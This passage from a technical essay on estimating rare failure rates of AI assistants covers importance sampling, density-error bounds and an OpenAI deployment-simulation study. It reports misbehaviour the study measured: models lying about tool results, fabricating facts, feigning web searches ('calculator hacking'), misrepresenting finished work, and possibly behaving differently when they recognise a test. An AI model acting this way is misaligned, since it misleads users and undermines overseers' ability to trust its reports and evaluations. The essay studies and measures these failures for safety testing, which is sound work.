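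By the same loose analogy, a bootstrap over conversation logs can miss a failure caused by one extreme user or message. Suppose the assistant fails only on a kind of message found in one conversation in a million, and the log holds 100,000 conversations. About 90% of such logs contain no such message. Their resamples contain none either, so a tester who uses the resampled logs as the target gets a range from zero to zero.

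Less data may be enough for a failure that builds up over several turns. The 10,000 labelled conversations in the example would probably contain no run of four requests for reassurance, since the expected number is 0.16. But they contain about 80 single requests by D users, which is enough to estimate the probability per turn and extrapolate to a run of four.

That extrapolation fails if a few users are extreme. Suppose one D user in 100 seeks reassurance with probability 0.9 at every turn. These people would be 1 in 10,000 users but would account for about 80% of the failures, and 37% of samples of 10,000 users would include none of them. Huang, Lam and Liu recommend first estimating how heavy the tail is, which they could do roughly with 10,000 observations, and then collecting more than n/p observations if it is heavy. A tester could try this on a numerical measure such as the number of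 requests for reassurance per user.

### Recomputing the rate under rival targets

The bootstrap stays within one model family, so a tester can also reweight the stored results to rival targets from other families. In their dyke example, Lemaître and colleagues estimated a flood probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ from 100,000 simulated cases, about 86 of which were floods. They then reweighted the same cases to shift the mean of each input by up to one standard deviation. The flow rate and the friction of the riverbed had large effects, while two riverbed heights had negligible effects. An engineer would therefore spend money on better data about flow and friction.

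The table applies the same idea to the example with D users. All five targets make other users seek reassurance with probability 0.02.

| Fitted target | Estimated failures per million conversations | Conversations with four requests, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users are D and seek reassurance with probability 0.2 | 8.1 | 16 |
| 0.15% are D, with probability 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1% are D, with probability 0.3 | 41 | 81 |
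| 1% are D, half with probability 0.1 and half with 0.3 | 21 | 41 |
| 1% are D, 99% of them with probability 0.2 and 1% with 0.9 | 41 | 82 |

The same 860 tests estimate each of these rates with a simulation error of about 10%, because the failures occur on the same histories under every target. The rates differ by a factor of up to 32.

A range of 1.3 to 41 failures per million isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the rival targets, and the true target may not be among them. Usage data can narrow the range by eliminating some of these targets. If a log of a million conversations contained about 16 with four requests for reassurance, most of the rival targets would be implausible. The two targets that give 41 failures per million predict nearly the same count of such conversations, but the tester could distinguish them by the share of D users' turns that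 seek reassurance, which is 30% under one and about 21% under the other.

### When reweighting breaks down

Reweighting works only if the tests include enough of the histories on which the assistant would fail under the rival target. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) adapts its exponential rule to rare events by computing the KL divergence with the target's failing histories in place of the whole target. For the rivals in the table, this divergence is just over 2 nats, so 860 tests are plenty.

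Rival simulators are much harder to compare this way. When the tester switches the target to another simulator, the simulators' probabilities no longer cancel, so the weight includes the ratio of their probabilities for every turn. UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b differed by an average of 39 nats per 100 tokens of real users' text, and a divergence of that size would require about 10¹⁷ tests.

Huang, Arief and colleagues aren't worried about very large ratios, because they regard such ratios as a sign that the fitted model is unreliable. That makes sense for a driving model with a few parameters. For two simulators, however, the ratio may be large only because they spell or punctuate differently, which has little bearing on the failure rate. The tester can reweight only the features that matter, such as how often users seek reassurance, or run new tests with the rival simulator.

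Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a stopping rule based on the estimated variance will probably be met within a fixed number of samples, however hard the problem is. They suggest instead trusting the estimate if the largest weight's share of the total is, on average, below a threshold such as 1%. For a failure rate, the tester would apply this check to the failed tests, so getting below 1% requires at least 100 failures.

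Another check fits a generalised Pareto curve to the largest weights and estimates its shape parameter, k̂, which is higher when the weights have a heavier tail. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) treats reweighted estimates as unreliable if k̂ exceeds 0.7. It also recommends computing k̂ for the weights multiplied by the results, which in a failure test leaves only the weights of the failures. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a stricter limit for small samples, 1 − 1/log₁₀ S for S draws, which is 0.5 with 100 draws and reaches 0.7 at about 2,200. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) combines this check with a single parameter that controls how far the target moves. A tester could similarly change the target gradually and stop when k̂ gets too high.

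None of these checks can detect histories that the tests never reached. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which one outcome out of N has about half the target's probability, but the proposal draws all N equally often. Until that outcome turns up, all the observed weights are equal and the largest-weight check passes. A rare user who causes half of all failures would go undetected in the same way until they appeared in the tests. Tests that stop after four turns provide no information about a rival target in which most failures occur after 20 turns.

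### A stated bound on the density error

A tester who can't list all the plausible targets can instead assume a limit on how wrong p̂ is. By the bias identity, μ̂/μ is the average of p̂(h)/p(h) over real failing histories, provided p̂ gives no probability to failing histories that never occur in real use. If that average lies between 1/Γ and Γ, then

μ̂/Γ ≤ μ ≤ Γ · μ̂.

With an estimate of 8.08 per million and Γ = 3, the range is 2.7 to 24 per million. Adding a 10% simulation error widens it to about 2.2 to 29.

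Survey statisticians use similar ranges. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on a 2013 method by Aronow and Lee, which bounds a population's mean when each person's chance of being in the sample is unknown but lies between two fixed values. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) lets a person's observed characteristics affect selection by any amount and applies the limits 1/Γ and Γ only to what those characteristics leave unexplained. The paper notes that this generally permits a smaller Γ. A tester could similarly correct p̂ for traits with known frequencies, then use Γ only for the remaining error.

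The method's weakness is that choosing Γ comes close to assuming the answer. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) notes that for a yes-or-no outcome, a limit on the density ratio is equivalent to a limit on the outcome's average. Here, assuming that p̂ is wrong by at most a factor of three on failing histories is the same as assuming this about the failure rate, so the range is only as credible as the reasons for choosing Γ.

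Instead of choosing a single Γ, the tester can report results for several. *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (2021) recommends covering a wide range and asking experts which values are realistic. The tester can also report the Γ at which a decision would change. If a company will release an assistant only when its failure rate is below 50 per million, an estimate of 8.08 per million meets that condition for Γ up to about 6.2. People can then debate whether an error that large is plausible.

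To judge what is plausible, the tester can remove a known trait from the model and see how much the estimate changes. Without trait D, every user in the example would seek reassurance with the average probability of 0.0218, and the estimate would be about 72 times too low. Anyone who proposes Γ = 3 should therefore have a reason to think that no other trait like D is missing.

If a company has compared its past forecasts with the rates it later measured in deployment, the errors in those forecasts are more direct evidence. But they also have causes other than the target density. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the test environment and production affected their estimates more than changes in the conversations did. Past errors also tend to be for failures common enough to measure, so a Γ that covers them may be too small for rarer failures.

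## Measured errors from using stand-ins for real usage

The best direct evidence of how far a stand-in for real usage can mislead a tester comes from *deployment simulation*, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026. Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in logged conversations with an older one. Once the new model was in use, they measured the error of every forecast by counting failures in its own traffic. The method draws its histories straight from logs and never computes their probability, so its errors show how far off forecasts can be when a tester uses an earlier deployment's histories, but not how well any fitted target scores a history.

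### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The data came from four deployments of "Thinking" models, with about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were other faults, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply of every conversation, real or simulated. If this grader missed half the failures in some category, the forecast and the measured rate would both be half the true rate, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

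The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day. Afterwards they found two mistakes in the figures for the competing methods, and correcting them made those methods look better. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

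Each error here is the larger of the forecast rate and the real rate, divided by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the three forecast deployments. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of forecast | Error of reusing GPT-5.2's rate |
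|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5-fold | 5.1-fold |

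The simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate in 15 of the 20 categories. The simpler assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 did would have been within a factor of two in 13, with about the same median error. Its largest error would have been about fivefold, whereas the simulation's was 21-fold, for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

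Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this naive assumption, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each method by its average loss, in nats per reply, when predicting whether a reply would fail. Simulation's loss was 0.00097 nats lower than the naive assumption's for lying about tools, but 0.00100 higher for fabricated facts and 0.00057 higher for calculator hacking. This kind of score depends mostly on common failures. Underestimating a failure that occurs in one reply in 10 million by a factor of 21 would have added only about 0.0000002 nats to the average loss, so the score is not useful for judging forecasts of very rare failures.

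Simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suspect that their pipeline has a fixed bias, which would matter most when the old rate was already nearly right. Across all the deployments, simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

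The team also compared simulation with "Challenging Prompts", OpenAI's test sets of production prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. These prompts have no weights, so for each category the team fitted a line, on a logarithmic scale, through three earlier models' test scores and real failure rates, and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's failure rate from its test score. This method needs fewer resources than importance sampling, but it is unreliable when the test score is zero. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, against a real rate of 11.4. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, and the estimate was 0.1 per 100,000, against a real rate of 4.6.

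Simulation came closer than the fitted lines in six of the nine categories where both were available. The p-value was 0.006 in the blind analysis and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they had seen the outcomes by then.

### Old prefixes and an imperfect test environment

A forecast can be wrong because the histories have changed or because the new model behaves differently in the test than in production. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate on prefixes from its own traffic, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

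r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] · [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket is the *prefix error*. Both of its rates come from the same model in the same test environment, so only the histories differ. The second bracket is the *environment error*. Its histories come from the same deployment, but the environment differs. In importance sampling notation, the prefix error is a mistake in p and the environment error is a mistake in f.

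The largest prefix error in any category is the 2.5-fold error mentioned earlier. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have made that behaviour at least eight times too rare. The team thinks this happened mainly because they generated replies with different software from the production system, a problem they have since fixed. Errors from tools are harder to fix because tool results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of the web.

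The two errors can also point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the prefixes were right.

The figure of 2.5 is the nearest thing to a measurement of how wrong a target density can be when it comes from an earlier deployment. But it was obtained under favourable conditions, with the same product, successive models, and sampling periods less than two months apart. It also comes from the imperfect environment. If that environment suppressed nearly all calculator hacking, comparing two tiny rates gives only weak evidence of how the choice of prefixes affects the behaviour in production.

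Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from an entire deployment, partly to guard against seasonal changes. They now think using only the most recent traffic might have reduced the prefix error.

### WildChat in place of production data

Outsiders can't resample OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They took 100,000 random conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when the prefixes came from recent production traffic. This increase is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from people who had agreed to their publication.

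Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors in the accompanying post, mainly because they used different data and summarised it differently. They added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. Their 19 categories include biological risk, but not evaluation awareness or sexual content involving minors, which are among the paper's 20. For the misalignment categories, the paper gives an average error of 2.5-fold if the grader can read the model's private reasoning and 3.1-fold if it can't, as would be usual for an outsider. The post gives 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold. Sheahan and Carroll say in a footnote that the additional models may explain such differences.

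The headline figure, that 95% of predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, allows errors of up to 11-fold. This is compatible with an average error of 2.44-fold because the figure describes nearly the worst cases. The post also reports that WildChat's errors were 1.86 times those of simulation, whereas the paper's averages imply a ratio of 1.4. The two ratios have different baselines, since the post compares WildChat with prefixes from each model's own deployment, which have no prefix error, and the paper compares it with prefixes from earlier deployments.

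Sheahan and Carroll consider six categories closest to agentic use, where a model works through a task with tools. These include fabricated facts, lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. The post's most worrying result is that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That ratio can't describe the typical error, since nearly all predictions were within 11-fold. A few misses of a hundredfold or more probably account for it, and they would be a serious problem for a tester who needed one of those rates. Calculator hacking was not always misestimated, since GPT-5.1 did it at about the same rate with WildChat prefixes as in real use.

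WildChat was also a fairly weak guide to which of two models was safer. Comparisons based on it identified the model with the lower real failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Overall rankings look far more stable, but that may be misleading. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag responses it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97), even though everyday chats are very different from contrived provocations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, may drive both rankings. If so, a tester can get the ranking right with a badly wrong target density,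 and agreement between rankings is poor evidence that either set of histories resembles real use.

### From counted failures to weighted ones

For a tester who weights histories, the prefix error is roughly a minimum. Even a density model that reproduced GPT-5.2's transcripts perfectly would have been wrong about GPT-5.4's failures by a factor of up to 2.5. Any flaws in the fitted model would add to that error, and none of these experiments measured them. So 2.5 would be an optimistic choice for Γ, the assumed limit on the target's error.

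The failures were also common compared with those importance sampling is meant to estimate. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The failure in the example with dependent users, at about one in 500,000 replies, would be too rare to measure this way. Within the measured range, errors were only slightly larger for rarer failures. The median error was 1.2-fold for the five categories above 100 per 100,000 and 1.5-fold for the five below 10 per 100,000, a difference that could be due to chance because the counts were small. The errors at one in 10 million can't be estimated from these data.

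Each simulation also covers only one reply, which follows earlier replies from the older model. The team tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve its estimates. That result is reassuring for faults that appear in one reply, such as an invented fact, but it is weaker evidence about failures that develop over a conversation, where an error in the user's behaviour compounds from turn to turn.

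If an assistant fails catastrophically in one of every 10 million conversations, a million prefixes have a 90% chance of containing no failure. Williams and colleagues give this example to explain why they suggest skewed sampling with a correction. They cite Wu and Hilton (2024) and Angell and colleagues for this method, but neither team had to find the probability of a history that a real user might write.

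A company can put off that problem as long as it selects from its own log. Suppose the log has 100 million prefixes and the assistant would fail on ten of them. A classifier ranks the prefixes by risk and places eight of the ten in the top 1%. The tester runs all one million prefixes in the top 1%, plus a random one in 1,000 of the rest, about 99,000. Each failure in the top group counts once, and each failure in the random sample counts 1,000 times. The estimate is almost always 8 in 100 million, which is 20% too low. About one run in 500 includes one of the other two failures, and the estimate rises to 1 in 100,000, about 100 times too high. The average over many runs is exactly right, and the method takes 1.1 million tests instead of 100 million.

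OpenAI's LASER tool could do the ranking. It combines simple classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to find conversations worth testing. To estimate a failure rate from its selections, a tester would also need each conversation's probability of selection.

No selection rule can help if the log has no suitable prefixes. Williams and colleagues warn that a model with new abilities may fail in situations that old conversations never reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this general kind, in which a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. A tester would have to create the missing histories, and weighting them would again require a fitted target.

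### Checking a fitted target against known failure rates

A tester can check a fitted target by using it to estimate failure rates that are already known. The test should use the assistant that produced the known rates, so that a discrepancy doesn't come from a change of model. OpenAI made a similar comparison to check a simulated environment for coding agents. It had GPT-5.4 redo the last turn of its own internal coding sessions, with another model simulating the tools, and got misbehaviour rates about as high as the real ones. If the environment is accurate, the same comparison can be used to check the target.

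The bias identity lets us use each known failure rate to compute the average of p̂(h)/p(h) over the histories that lead to that failure. Twenty categories give twenty averages, each for a different region of the target distribution. But a rare failure may lie in a region that these categories don't cover, or cover only at the edge.

The example with dependent users shows how quickly a good result can become inaccurate. Suppose the assistant has four separate faults, which appear half the time after a conversation opens with one, two, three and four consecutive requests for reassurance, respectively. The tester's target sets the probability that a dependent user makes such a request at 0.1 per turn, but the true probability is 0.2.

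| Requests in a row before the fault | True rate (per million conversations) | Estimated rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,900 | 10,400 | 1.05-fold |
| Two | 398 | 248 | 1.6-fold |
| Three | 44 | 9 | 4.9-fold |
| Four | 8.1 | 0.58 | 14-fold |

A tester who checked only the most common fault would find an error of 5% and might well trust the target. The error is small because ordinary users account for most of those failures, and the target describes ordinary users correctly. A second check, on the fault after two requests, would show that the error grows as the failure gets rarer. Known failures are therefore most informative when they form a series that leads towards the unknown one. Two such checks can reveal more than correct results on twenty unrelated categories.

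### Comparing weighted tests with logs

The tester can use the weights for another check, which doesn't require any failures. Let g(h) be 1 if a history has some feature, such as four requests for reassurance, and 0 otherwise. The weighted average (1/n) Σ wᵢ g(hᵢ) converges to the share of histories with that feature under the fitted target, and the tester can compare this average with the share in a log.

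This comparison can also expose mistakes in q, which work on the target alone would not reveal. For instance, if a tester forgot to allow for an output filter that rejects half of all drafts, the weight of a four-turn conversation would be 16 times too high. The weighted share of conversations with four requests would then be about 260 per million, compared with about 16 per million in the log.

The check works well only for features that the proposal makes common. The average weight is a poor first test, although in theory it should be 1. With the best proposal from the example, about half of all 860-test runs would miss the most common kind of conversation entirely. In those runs, the average weight is usually below 0.1, even though the target and the weights are correct and the estimated failure rate is sound.

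### Why a discriminator can pass a bad target

In their coding experiment, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a *discriminator* to test how realistic their simulated tool results were. It was given the start of a session and two versions of the last turn, one real and one in which a model had simulated the tools' results, and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the discriminator picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

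This is an impressive result for the tools, but both versions shared the same opening, so the experiment didn't test whether simulated users write what real users would. A score near 50% also shows only that this discriminator couldn't tell the two versions apart.

Even a perfect discriminator would be too blunt for rare failures. If it has to judge whether a single history is real or simulated, and both are equally likely, its highest possible accuracy is

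1/2 + TV(p, p̂)/2,

where TV is the total variation between the two distributions. Now suppose the simulator is flawless except that it never produces one kind of conversation, which has a probability of 10⁻⁵ in real use. The total variation is 10⁻⁵, so the perfect discriminator is right 50.0005% of the time, and it would do no better with pairs. Distinguishing that from guessing, at two standard errors, would take about 40 billion judgements. If the assistant fails only in conversations of the missing kind, the estimated failure rate is zero.

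Someone who knew what to look for would need far less data, because 300,000 real histories would very probably include at least one conversation of the missing kind. The discriminator's accuracy is an average over all histories, nearly all of which are fine.

A discriminator can also reject a target that would give the right answer, for instance because simulated users never make the spelling mistakes that the assistant ignores anyway.

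Discriminators are more useful for finding test histories that look like tests. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify whether conversations came from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional evaluations. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make cell weights wrong even if every cell covered a single narrow topic.

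### Counting after release

The most thorough check is to publish a forecast and count failures once the model is in use, as OpenAI did. Its sample of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations was large enough for the 20 categories. To rule out new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample, which limited their claim to behaviours with rates above about 1 in 35,000. If a known failure never occurred in the sample, the upper 95% limit on its rate would be about 4 per million, which would not contradict a forecast of either one in a million or one in 10 million.

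Larger counts may now be possible. OpenAI says it monitors all tool-using activity in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misalignment. A billion monitored replies would contain about 100 instances of a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies. Even if the monitor also raised 1,000 false alarms, people could read everything it flagged.
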